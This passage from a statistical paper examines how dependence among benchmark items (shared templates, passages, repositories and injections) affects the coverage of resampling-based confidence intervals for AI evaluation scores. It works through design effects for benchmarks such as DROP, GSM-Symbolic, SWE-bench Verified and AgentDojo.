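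In the running example, the median settles within about a point of the full score, and the half-width remains 15.9 points. This half-width is more than four true standard errors, so the interval almost always contains the target. The interval is reproducible but as wide as one from a single draw of 32 items. An analyst could get practically the same interval by assuming a design effect of $n/R$, or about 31.

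### Auerbach's noise test

The fixed set is closely related to Auerbach's noise test, in which the analyst in effect chooses the standard error. That test rejects a mean $\mu$ when

$$\left|Z + \frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar s-\mu)}{h}\right| > 1.96,$$

where $Z$ is artificial standard normal noise and $h$ is a number that the analyst chooses.

Setting $h = \hat s\sqrt{n/R}$ turns the second term into $\delta$, so the test has the same form as the mean-type test, with $Z$ replacing the error from drawing items. Averaging the test decisions over many values of $Z$ gives the same confidence function, up to the normal approximation, and the same fixed set. Without the randomness, the mean-type interval is therefore the full average plus or minus a multiple of the naive standard error. The multiplier is 1.2 at $\beta = 0.005$ and 5.2 at $\beta = 0.04$, compared with 1.96 for a conventional interval.

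Leung objects that for any fixed $h$, the noise test is "almost always either conservative or anti-conservative", meaning it rejects the true mean too rarely or too often. Leung instead argues for resampling, based on the formula for $R$ and its theoretical upper limit, which is $n^2$ pairs for the U-type statistic.

The calculations support Leung on one point. An analyst who takes $R$ from the formula and draws once has no constant left to choose, and the resulting mean-type interval covers the target 92% of the time in the running example. But the benefit comes from the formula, since noise with $h = \hat s\,n^{1/4}$ would do equally well. The upper limit of $n^2$ gives little protection. It allows a million pairs for 1,000 items, but with only 100,000 the U-type interval in the running example would cover the target about 62% of the time.

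The objection that the analyst is choosing the standard error applies fully to the fixed set. Neither Song nor Leung gives a formula for $\beta$, and Leung's advice to choose a small value leads to the intervals that are too short. Leung's criticism of a fixed $h$ also applies to the table above, where coverage in the running example ranges from 36% to 99%.

### What a report must state

To reproduce an interval from a single draw, another analyst needs the random seed, the number of draws $R$ and the statistic used. The seed determines which positions in a file are selected, so the report must also include the order of the items and the software that generated the random numbers. If the analyst follows Song's version, the report should also include the subsample size, the type of critical value and any bias adjustment.

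A published seed lets others repeat the calculation, but it does not show how many seeds the analyst tried. Choosing the seed and $R$ before seeing the scores protects better against this kind of selection. Gasparin and Ramdas know of no foolproof way to stop people from rerunning a randomised method until they like the result. They recommend randomised versions for automated pipelines and non-randomised ones where people are involved.

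To get the same set, analysts must also fix $\beta$ and the number of repeated draws $L$. With $L = 1{,}000$, the share of accepting tests has a standard error of about 0.007, larger than a $\beta$ of 0.005. Ritzwoller and Romano let the user choose how far apart two runs may be and how often they may exceed that limit, then add draws until the remaining variation is small enough. For the ends of two analysts' mean-type sets to agree within a tenth of a point 95% of the time, each analyst needs about 1.1 million repeated draws at $\beta = 0.005$ and 230,000 at $\beta = 0.04$, by the normal approximation. For scores of 0 and 1, they can instead use the binomial formula, which requires neither a seed nor $L$.

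Analysts also need the same item scores to compute the same interval. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, point out that some language models give varying answers even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from their output. Running the benchmark again may therefore produce different scores, so the evaluator should publish the score on every item. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

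A report with a fixed interval should state the design effect implied by the interval's width, which is the squared ratio of its half-width to the naive half-width. A reader who sees "$\beta = 0.005$" is unlikely to realise that the interval is shorter than one for independent items, but a design effect of 0.4 makes this obvious.

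## How much dependence the intervals withstand

Leung's theorem guarantees 95% coverage in the limit for any fixed design effect $D$, but a real benchmark has a finite number of items $n$. For an interval from a single draw, we can calculate the approximate coverage for any $D$ and $n$, which shows how much dependence the interval can withstand.

### Coverage as a function of the design effect

In the mean-type statistic, the resampling part has variance 1 and the bias part has a variance of about $RD/n$. The two parts are uncorrelated, because the error from the draw averages zero whatever the benchmark's scores are. The total variance is therefore about $1 + RD/n$, while the interval allows only for 1:

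$$\text{coverage} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+RD/n}}\right) - 1$$

For the U-type statistic, let $w$ be the error of the full average in units of its true standard error, and let $\kappa = \sqrt R/n$. At the true mean, the statistic is approximately $Z + \kappa(Dw^2 - 1)$, where $Z$ is the standard normal error from the draw. A given benchmark has a fixed $w$, and the test then accepts the true mean with probability $\Phi(1.645 + \kappa - \kappa D w^2)$. Averaging over benchmarks gives

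$$\text{coverage} \approx \int \Phi\big(1.645 + \kappa - \kappa D w^2\big)\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

which has to be computed numerically. Both formulas assume that the full average is close to normal.

The table applies them to the running example of 1,000 items from 50 templates, and to two variants with other values of the intraclass correlation $\rho$. The half-widths are for $\rho = 0.3$.

| Interval | Half-width (points) | Coverage, ρ = 0 (D = 1) | Coverage, ρ = 0.3 (D = 6.7) | Coverage, ρ = 0.6 (D = 12.4) |
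|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.8 | 95% | 55% | 42% |
| Clustered by template | 7.4 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Mean-type, 32 items | 15.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| U-type, 3,969 pairs | 7.4 (typical) | 95% | 87% | 79% |

Only the clustered interval widens as the dependence gets stronger. Its coverage is slightly below 95% because it estimates the variance from only 50 groups.

The U-type interval loses coverage mainly on benchmarks whose full average is far from the target. If the full average is one true standard error from the target, the U-type interval still contains the target in about 90% of draws. If it is two standard errors (7.5 points) away, the U-type interval contains the target in 51% of draws, compared with 85% for the mean-type interval. Drawing new pairs doesn't help, because it doesn't change the benchmark's full average.

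With the recommended numbers of draws, $RD/n$ equals $D/\sqrt n$ for the mean-type statistic, and $\kappa D$ equals $0.63\,D/n^{1/3}$ for the U-type statistic. The tolerable design effect therefore grows like $\sqrt n$ for the mean-type statistic but only like $n^{1/3}$ for the U-type statistic. The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| D | Naive, any n | Mean-type, n = 500 | Mean-type, n = 1,000 | Mean-type, n = 10,000 | U-type, n = 500 | U-type, n = 1,000 | U-type, n = 10,000 |
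|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 46% | 90% | 91% | 94% | 79% | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 34% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 65% | 69% | 83% |
| 50 | 22% | 72% | 78% | 89% | 46% | 50% | 66% |

If an evaluator accepts 90% coverage, the mean-type interval tolerates a design effect of about 13 with 1,000 items, and the U-type interval tolerates about 5. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3 and the sources are of equal size, the benchmark needs at least 24 sources for the mean-type interval and 70 for the U-type. With 10,000 items, these minimums rise to about 73 and 320. A bigger benchmark needs more sources because the recommended number of draws goes up and the intervals get shorter.

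No benchmark is large enough for every design effect, since coverage falls towards zero as $D$ rises with $n$ held fixed.

### Simulations in which the methods break down

To test the limits, Leung changed the simulation with families and cities so that people in the same city share a random amount and there are few cities. With 1,200 people and a correlation of 0.5 within cities, the design effect is 20.5 for 30 cities and 60.5 for 10. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected the true mean. Each range covers five choices for the number of draws, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the recommended number.

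| Cities | Test | Simulated false rejections | Predicted by the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Mean-type | 9.13–17.83% | 9–15% |
| 30 | U-type | 25.70–33.58% | 25–33% |
| 10 | Mean-type | 17.83–29.45% | 17–29% |
| 10 | U-type | 48.93–56.55% | 48–56% |

The formulas come within about a percentage point of the simulations, except at the top of the mean-type range for 30 cities, which is listed as 17.83% while the formula gives 15%. The same 17.83% is listed as the bottom of the range for 10 cities, where it matches the formula, so the 30-city figure may be a copying error.

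With ten cities, the U-type test rejects the true mean about half the time, and a naive test would reject it about 80% of the time. An analyst who knew which city each observation came from could run an ordinary t-test on the ten city averages, which in this design would reject the true mean exactly 5% of the time. Kojevnikov and Song show that a t-test of this kind works in large samples with as few as two large groups, if the group averages are close to normal. Their impossibility result applies to a single group, which is the situation of an analyst who knows nothing about the dependence.

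The intervals can also cover the true mean less often than they should when there are no large groups. Song simulated observations on a random network in which the correlation between two observations fades with the number of steps between them. In the hardest case, observations had two links on average, and the correlation was 0.37 between direct neighbours, 0.14 at two steps and 0.05 at three. The nominal 95% U-type interval covered the true mean about 85% of the time with permutation critical values and 81% with the normal cut-off. The mean-type interval covered it 86% or 87% of the time. Coverage did not clearly improve when the number of observations rose from 500 to 2,000.

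The design effect in that case is modest. An observation has on average at most $2^k$ others at a distance of $k$ steps, each with correlation $e^{-k}$, so

$$D \le 1 + \sum_{k\ge 1} \left(\frac{2}{e}\right)^k \approx 3.8$$

When observations had only one link on average, the same sum was at most 1.6. In that case, the U-type interval with permutation values covered the true mean 92% or 93% of the time.

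Part of the shortfall comes from Song's larger subsamples. With 500 observations, the ratio of bias to noise from the draw is about three times as large for these subsamples as for Leung's recommended number of single pairs. By the formula above, Leung's pairs would give about 91% coverage at a design effect of 3.8.

If each observation had three links on average, the terms of the sum would be $(3/e)^k$, which grow with distance. The design effect would then increase with the size of the network, and root-n consistency would fail even though each observation had only a few direct neighbours.

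### Too few sources

Root-n consistency fails most clearly when a benchmark grows by adding items from a fixed number of sources. The table shows this for the running example, as the benchmark's makers write more items from the same 50 templates.

| Items | D | True standard error (points) | Mean-type half-width and coverage | U-type half-width and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 3.75 | 15.9 points, 92% | 7.4 points, 87% |
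| 10,000 | 61 | 3.57 | 9.0 points, 88% | 3.4 points, 62% |
| 100,000 | 601 | 3.55 | 5.1 points, 75% | 1.6 points, 33% |

The true standard error barely changes, but both intervals keep shrinking because the rules for $R$ depend only on the number of items. Their coverage eventually goes to zero. The clustered interval stays at about 7 points on either side and keeps its coverage.

The average converges on the target only if every source's share of the items shrinks to zero or the dependence within sources is limited in some other way. Hansen and Lee (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples*, give the example of a group of identical observations that always makes up a fixed share of the data. The average then depends on that group's random value, however large the sample. Kojevnikov and Song prove that the same condition on group shares is necessary and sufficient for a consistent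 estimate of the variance. So with a handful of large sources, even an evaluator with perfect labels cannot estimate the standard error precisely and has to allow for this, for instance by using a t-distribution.

Root-n consistency needs more than shrinking shares. If the items within a source may depend on each other in any way, the sum of the squared source sizes must grow no faster than $n$. *Bootstrap Inference with a Randomly Assigned Regressor* (2026) uses this condition to exclude a small number of very large clusters. If the sources do grow, the covariances within them must be limited too. The condition follows from the design effect for sources of unequal size $n_c$ with a common correlation:

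$$D = 1 + \rho\left(\frac{\sum_c n_c^2}{n} - 1\right)$$

The fraction in this formula is the average size of the source that a randomly chosen item comes from. Consider a benchmark with 500 items that each have their own source and another 500 drawn from five long documents, 100 from each. It has 505 sources, ten times as many as the running example, but the fraction is 50.5. With $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is about 16, and the U-type interval would cover the target about 74% of the time.

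### Templates crossed with documents

Some benchmarks apply every template to every document, for example by asking the same 25 questions about each of 40 contracts. Each item then shares its template with 39 others and its document with 24 others. MGSM has the same structure because it asks every question in every language.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derived the exact variance of an average over such data, for a model in which each score is the sum of a row effect, a column effect and an individual error. Let $\rho_A$ be the share of the score variance due to templates and $\rho_B$ the share due to documents. For a full table of $A$ templates and $B$ documents, Owen's formula gives

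$$D = 1 + (B-1)\rho_A + (A-1)\rho_B$$

With 25 templates, 40 documents and shares of 0.15 each, the design effect is 10.5 and the standard error of a 70% score is 4.7 points. The mean-type interval covers the target about 91% of the time and the U-type interval about 81%.

More data of the same kind does not bring coverage up to 95%. In a square table with $N$ templates, $N$ documents and $n = N^2$ items, the design effect grows in proportion to $N = \sqrt n$. Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, finds that the error of the average therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, or $n^{-1/4}$, instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For the mean-type statistic with $R = \sqrt n$, the ratio $RD/n$ approaches $\rho_A + \rho_B$. With shares of 0.15, coverage stays at 91% however large the benchmark becomes. Coverage of the U-type interval falls as the benchmark grows, from 82% at 1,000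 items to 75% at 10,000 and 60% at a million.

If the numbers of templates and documents differ, the smaller one sets the limit. Chiang, Kato and Sasaki, in *Inference for High-Dimensional Exchangeable Arrays*, split the average of a crossed table into separate averages for each type of source, plus interactions. Only adding documents reduces the error in the average over documents. With ten documents and a document share of 0.15, the standard error of a 70% score is at least 5.6 points, even with unlimited templates.

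Even a very large data set can have too much dependence for the intervals to be reliable. Owen's data from the film service Netflix contain over 100 million ratings, and the average rating shares its film with about 56,200 others. If films accounted for 10% of the variance, the design effect would exceed 5,600. The mean-type interval would then cover the true mean about 88% of the time, and the U-type interval about a third of the time.

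The resampling intervals have an advantage in one kind of crossed design, where templates and documents have no effect on average but some templates suit some documents. Menzel models this as the product of a template effect and a document effect, both with mean zero. Two items that share a template are then dependent but uncorrelated, so the average is root-n consistent. But its distribution is not normal even in large samples, and Menzel shows that the usual variance estimate for crossed data is inconsistent. Leung's theorem still applies because it requires root-n consistency but not normality.

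### Adjusting for a slower rate

Leung's Remark 4 adjusts the method for averages whose error shrinks like $n^{-\delta}$, more slowly than the root-n rate. An analyst who knows $\delta$ can draw fewer items so that $\sqrt R\,n^{-\delta}$ still goes to zero. Leung gives no new rule for $R$, but we can repeat the original argument and minimise the sum of the bias, $\sqrt R\,n^{-\delta}$, and the error from the draw, $1/\sqrt R$. This gives $R = n^\delta$, which equals the usual $\sqrt n$ when $\delta = 1/2$.

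For a square table of templates and documents, $\delta$ is 1/4. A benchmark of 1,000 items would then allow about six draws, and the interval would be 70% plus or minus 37 points, which extends past 100%. Since the half-width shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, halving it would take 256 times as many items. For the U-type statistic, the same reasoning gives about 40 pairs instead of 3,969, and a typical half-width of 23 points. With a fixed number of sources, $\delta$ is zero, and the condition fails for any growing number of draws.

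An analyst can rarely know the rate, because it depends on how the scores vary within each source as well as on how many sources there are. Hansen and Lee demonstrate this with $n^{1-\alpha}$ groups of $n^\alpha$ observations each, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1:

| Dependence within each group | Error of the average shrinks like |
|---|---|
| None | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Correlation fades in proportion to distance | $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ |
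| All observations identical | $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$ |
| Random walk (each value adds a new random step to the last) | $n^{-(1/2-\alpha)}$ |

The last case cannot arise with scores of 0 and 1, because the variance of a random walk grows without limit, but the other three can. Hansen and Lee add that different variables in the same data set may converge at different rates. On a benchmark, one system might solve either all or none of the items from a template, while another makes errors that are unrelated across items. The right $\delta$ would then differ between the two systems.

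*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) finds the same sensitivity in a setting closer to AI evaluation. It estimates a system's average rating when each user rates several answers and some ratings are missing. The estimate converges at the usual rate if a user's ratings are weakly related, and more slowly if they are strongly related and the number of ratings per user grows.

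Zeng and colleagues don't need to know which case applies, because they know which user gave each rating and can estimate the variance from the totals for each user. Hansen and Lee prove more generally that, with known groups, the average divided by its clustered standard error has the same normal limit at any of these rates, provided that no group is too large. Using Remark 4 therefore requires knowing the rate, while using the clustered standard error does not. The most natural evidence about the rate would be the grouping of the items, which the evaluator doesn't know.

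## Shared templates and source documents in real test sets

With 1,000 items, the U-type interval covers the target about 94% of the time at a design effect of 2 and 50% of the time at a design effect of 50. Real benchmarks span this range because their makers reuse sources in different ways. Reuse saves work because one passage can support a dozen questions and a script can turn one template into hundreds of items. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. It also found that 27.0% relied on convenience sampling and 17.1% used random or stratified sampling.

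Few evaluators have measured the resulting dependence. But if they publish both standard errors, we can recover the design effect and a rough intraclass correlation:

$$D = \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}}\right)^2, \qquad \rho \approx \frac{D-1}{m-1},$$

where $m$ is the average number of items per source.

### Several questions about one passage

DROP is a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic with facts from a Wikipedia passage. RACE-H takes its passages and questions from English exams for Chinese high-school students. Miller published standard errors for Anthropic models on both tests and on MGSM, where the translations of each question form a group. The last three columns follow from the formulas above.

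| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | D | ρ | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many items as RACE-H but is equivalent to far fewer independent ones. It has 16 questions per passage, compared with about three in RACE-H, and its scores are also more strongly correlated within passages.

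The correlations are less certain than the design effects. Given the rounding in the published standard errors alone, the correlation for RACE-H could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12. The DROP calculation assumes that every passage has the same number of questions. If that number had a standard deviation half its mean, the correlation would be about 0.43.

Local dependence is plausible for sets like these. An item in DROP shares its passage with about 15 others, or 0.16% of the benchmark, and hundreds of passages contribute to the average. The coverage formulas imply that the U-type interval would contain the target about 90% of the time, with a typical half-width of 3.3 points. The mean-type interval would contain it 94% of the time, but with a half-width of 8.5 points. The clustered interval has a half-width of only 2.6 points, so an evaluator who knows which items share a passage has no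 reason to use the U-type or mean-type interval. The naive interval, with a half-width of 0.9 points, would contain the target 48% of the time.

Passages may also be related to each other. Many DROP passages summarise American football games, so a system that reads such summaries badly will lose points on many passages at once. Clustering by passage does not account for this dependence, which matters if the share of football passages would vary between repetitions of the benchmark.

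Sharing a source does not always matter. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 language models that grade other models' output, to see whether their verdicts change when someone rewords the instructions. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, and all four reuse sources:

| Task | Items | Source records |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 250 | 50 topics |
| Coherence of summaries | 250 | 92 documents |
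| Factual accuracy | 250 | 125 questions |
| Preference between two answers | 130 | 68 questions |

Bellibatlu and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling single items, then recomputed them by resampling whole source records. No interval widened by more than 0.002, and no conclusion changed. The relevance task had the most items per source. Its interval was 0.016 wide when whole records were resampled, so its design effect was at most roughly 1.3.

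The result does not apply to ordinary accuracy scores. *JudgeSense* measures how often a model agrees with itself on an item after the instructions are reworded, minus how often it agrees with itself when the same instructions are repeated. A difficult topic can lower both rates and leave the difference almost unchanged.

Source labels are easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the *JudgeSense* analysis inferred the groups from item names and concluded that the accuracy and preference items had no shared sources. The data set had a field with the correct source records, but the analysis script did not read it.

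### Sets generated from templates

GSM-Symbolic turns 100 questions from GSM8K into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. The main version has 50 problems from each template, or 5,000 in all. The two harder versions, P1 and P2, add 100 and 50 templates made from the same questions.

Qiu found that templates explained between 74% and 84% of the variance in success rates, depending on the difficulty level. Qiu also repeatedly drew 100 problems from varying numbers of templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. At a within-template correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

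These correlations are for one small mathematics model, and the score on each problem is an average over 16 answers. Scores from one answer per problem would be less strongly correlated because they vary more by chance.

Dependence can be even stronger when a program generates many questions from each expert rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, built from 118 rules. A typical rule states which sensor readings indicate a fault and which repairs to consider. De Silva and colleagues estimate that the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. That implies a design effect of 51 and, if each rule produced the same number of questions, an intraclass correlation of about 0.9. When they grouped questions by rule to compute confidence intervals, they could not distinguish the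 top three systems, whose scores were within one point of each other.

BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492 questions from 325 templates, or about 180 per template. BBQ has no measured correlation available, so the table assumes 0.3, as in the running example. The last two columns give the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Items | Sources | ρ | D | Equivalent independent items | Mean-type coverage | U-type coverage |
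|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, main version | 5,000 | 100 templates | 0.74 | 37 | 134 | 89% | 67% |
| DiagnosticIQ | 6,690 | 118 rules | 0.9 | 51 | 130 | 88% | 62% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 325 templates | 0.3 (assumed) | 55 | 1,070 | 92% | 75% |

Although each item in GSM-Symbolic depends on only about 1% of the others, local dependence is not a plausible assumption, because the benchmark grew mostly by adding problems per template. That kind of growth shortens the resampling intervals without making the score much more accurate. The assumption would be plausible for a test set that grew by adding templates and kept the number of problems from each one small.

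Grouping by template or rule may still miss some of the dependence. DiagnosticIQ takes its answer options from a pool of 193 observations and repairs, so each observation or repair appears in more than 100 questions on average, often for different rules. A system that misunderstands one common repair could fail questions from many rules. All the questions also share only ten wordings.

BBQ shows that the design effect can also be below 1. In half of the questions from each template, the context is ambiguous and the right answer is "unknown". In the other half, the context settles the answer. A system that always answers "unknown" therefore scores exactly 50% on every template. Its overall score would be the same whichever templates the makers had drawn, so the design effect is zero. Right and wrong answers no longer cancel out within each template when evaluators report the two kinds of context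 separately, as they usually do.

### Attack variants, injections and translations

Safety tests often create many items from a small number of harmful requests. AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out such requests, has 110 basic tasks. Each appears in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tools to use, giving 440 items. The design effect is at most 4, the number of versions per task. If the correlation between versions of the same task were 0.7, the design effect would be 3.1, and the U-type interval would cover the target about 91% of the time. Local dependence is plausible here, apart from causes that affect every item, such as a general tendency to refuse.

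Dependence is a bigger problem when families of related prompts are larger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that attack sets are generated from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. In its illustrative example, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family have a design effect of 3.4, which reduces the effective number of prompts by 71%. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray also found groups of related prompts in tests of robustness to attacks, using numerical representations of the text.

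Several answers to the same prompt are also related. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published test with five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total. Treating these answers as independent would overstate the evidence.

AgentDojo has overlapping groups. It tests whether an AI agent working on a user's task will follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, known as a prompt injection. The original version has four simulated environments and combines every user task in an environment with every injection there:

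| Environment | User tasks | Injections | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A test case shares its user task with about six others on average and its injection with 26 others. If user tasks and injections each accounted for 15% of the variance in attack success, the design effect would be

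$$D = 1 + 0.15 \times 5.7 + 0.15 \times 25.9 \approx 5.7.$$

At an attack success rate of 50%, the naive standard error would be 2.0 points and the true one 4.8. Most of the difference comes from having only 27 injections. The mean-type interval would cover the target about 92% of the time and the U-type interval about 87%.

Local dependence is doubtful for such a set because, as in any crossed table, adding both tasks and injections also increases the design effect.

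MGSM also has overlapping groups, and the design effect of 3.5 in Miller's data leaves out the covariances between items in the same language. If languages accounted for 2% of the variance, the 249 other items in the same language would add $249 \times 0.02$, or 5.0, to the design effect. This would raise the total to 8.5 and lower the coverage of the U-type interval from 93% to 88%. A reader interested only in these ten languages can leave out the additional 5.0 and treat MGSM as a set of 250 small groups, for which local dependence is plausible.

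### Tasks from a few repositories

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix reported problems in Python software. Of its 500 tasks, 231 come from Django, a framework for building websites. SymPy contributes 75 and Sphinx 44, and the other nine repositories account for the remaining 150. The average repository has 42 tasks, but because the sizes are so unequal, a randomly chosen task comes from a repository with 129 tasks on average.

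Qiu calculated how much of the variance in results lay between repositories for 129 publicly submitted systems. The median was 0.034. Using the formula for sources of unequal size,

$$D = 1 + 0.034 \times (129.2 - 1) \approx 5.4.$$

At a score of 70%, the naive standard error is 2.0 points, and this design effect raises it to 4.7.

The correlation varied widely between systems, from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of submissions, which corresponds to design effects between 1.9 and 10. Qiu also divided the tasks into three difficulty levels by how often other systems solved them. After removing the differences between these levels, the median correlation fell to 0.012, and the design effect would fall to 2.5. Much of the apparent repository effect therefore arises because some repositories have harder tasks than others.

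The coverage formula predicts that the U-type interval would contain the target about 87% of the time at a design effect of 5.4. But the formula assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which may not hold because Django alone would account for about two-thirds of the score's variance. Over repeated benchmarks, the average would mostly depend on whether the largest repository happened to be easy or hard. The distribution of the average would then depend on how difficulty varies between software projects, and 12 repositories are too few to estimate this well.

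Knowing which repository each task came from doesn't solve this problem. Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories and computed intervals by resampling whole repositories. These intervals covered the score on all 500 tasks only 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the intervals never covered that score, because every resample contained the same tasks.

Local dependence is a doubtful assumption if the target includes software from other repositories. It is more plausible if the target is only new tasks from the same 12 repositories, because the remaining dependence then comes from smaller overlaps, such as two tasks that involve the same file. The design effect from these overlaps would probably be close to 1, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

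### Subjects as sources

Many benchmarks label questions by subject but don't record their individual sources. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, an average of 246 per subject. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* compared resampling individual MMLU questions with resampling whole subjects, using five versions of one small language model ranked by their average score on MMLU and GSM8K.

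When the study resampled individual questions, MMLU contributed 9.0% of the variance of the combined score. When it resampled subjects, the contribution rose to 86.7%. Since the GSM8K part did not change, these shares imply that the variance of the MMLU score rose by a factor of about

$$\frac{0.867/0.133}{0.090/0.910} \approx 66.$$

For a score of 60%, that would increase the standard error from 0.4 to 3.4 points. The intraclass correlation would be about 0.27 if all subjects were the same size, but it is probably lower because a few large subjects account for much of the variance.

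The choice of resampling had much less effect on a comparison between two systems. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, the standard error of the top system's lead rose only from 0.402 to 0.414 points. Systems tend to find the same subjects difficult, so most of the subject effect cancels in the difference. MMLU is also only one of the six benchmarks, and the study still resampled the other five by item. The third-ranked system's lead nevertheless fell from 1.81 standard errors to 1.61, which put it just below the study's threshold of 1.645.

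Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how strongly the score differences between two systems are correlated within a subject on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subject categories of about 859 questions each. For nine pairs of neighbouring systems in the top ten, the median intraclass correlation was 0.001 and the median design effect was 1.88. Two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5 because the gap between the systems was concentrated in a few subjects. The individual estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 categories, but they show that a design effect estimated for one pair of systems may be far too small for another.

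MMLU's error bars are eight times too short only if its subjects are a sample from a wider range of possible subjects, and the leaderboard study explicitly does not claim that they are. The makers chose the subjects, and a second edition would probably cover the same ones. Qiu's result for MATH-500 is another reason not to read subject effects as evidence of shared sources. MMLU questions come from textbooks and practice exams, and two questions within a subject may be related because they come from the same exam. Resampling by subject includes that dependence but does not separate it from the differences between subjects.

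### Items that the same systems fail

Researchers can check whether the same models pass and fail the same items even without any labels. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* for four benchmarks with 1,005 to 1,221 test items each. Between 8 and 14 language models answered every item, so each item had one result per model. They measured how similar these sets of results were for every pair of items. They then shuffled each model's results among the items, which preserves the model's average score, and checked whether the similarities changed.

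On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, the overall distribution of similarities differed clearly from the shuffled ones ($p = 0.00002$). Tests of individual summary measures gave mixed results. The average of the simplest measure, the share of models with the same result on both items, had $p$-values between 0.52 and 0.60.

The average similarity over all item pairs is uninformative here because shuffling can't change it. For each model, the number of pairs with matching results depends only on how many items the model got right, which stays the same after shuffling.

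The significant results do not establish dependence between items either. Some items are harder than others for every model, so the lists for two very hard items will look alike even if the benchmark makers drew the items independently. Shuffling each model's results separately removes this agreement between models. We therefore expect a significant result for almost any benchmark with both easy and hard items, including one with a design effect of 1.

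Ailem and colleagues also recalculated the scores with 100,000 sets of random item weights. Individual models' scores changed by up to 10%, and on ANLI, a test of whether one text supports another, the top two models changed places in about half of the sets. Changes of this size can occur without any dependence between items, because random weights of this kind reproduce the naive standard error, which assumes independent items. With 1,200 independent items and 50% accuracy, the weighted scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 would lie about 6 points from the average.

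On ANLI, items with similar wording did not tend to have similar results. But the items also came with human explanations of why an earlier model had failed, and items with similar explanations did tend to have similar results. Some explanations mentioned weak arithmetic. Two items can therefore be related through the skill they require, even if their texts have little in common. Whether this relationship adds to the error of the score again depends on whether the mix of skills would change in a new version of the benchmark.

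### Near-duplicates and widely copied pages

Shared sources can be hardest to see in benchmarks assembled from web pages, because web authors copy from one another. Benchmark makers can easily delete exact copies, but reworded questions and partly copied explanations remain. If page A includes text adapted from page B, and B includes text adapted from page C, items from A and C may be related even though their texts do not overlap, and such links can connect most of a benchmark.

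Connection alone does not make the design effect large. Suppose the items form one long chain, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halves with each further step. Every item is then connected to every other, but

$$D = 1 + 2\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 3.$$

A less orderly example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that each of 10,000 items has two random links on average, and that the correlation is 0.3 for linked items, 0.09 at two steps and so on. For a large benchmark, the sum used earlier for Song's random network gives

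$$D = 1 + \sum_{k \ge 1} (2 \times 0.3)^k = 2.5.$$

The U-type interval would cover the target about 94% of the time, even though about 80% of the items would belong to a single connected group. An evaluator who found all the links and used connected groups as clusters would get a standard error much too small, as happens when all items form one group. Song's and Leung's methods have an advantage over the usual clustered formula in this case.

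The advantage disappears if the links spread faster than the correlation fades. With four links per item instead of two, root-n consistency would fail.

A widely copied page can cause the same failure by itself. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items come from copies of one popular page, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and all the other items are independent. The design effect is

$$D = 1 + 0.5 \times \frac{500 \times 499}{10{,}000} \approx 13.5.$$

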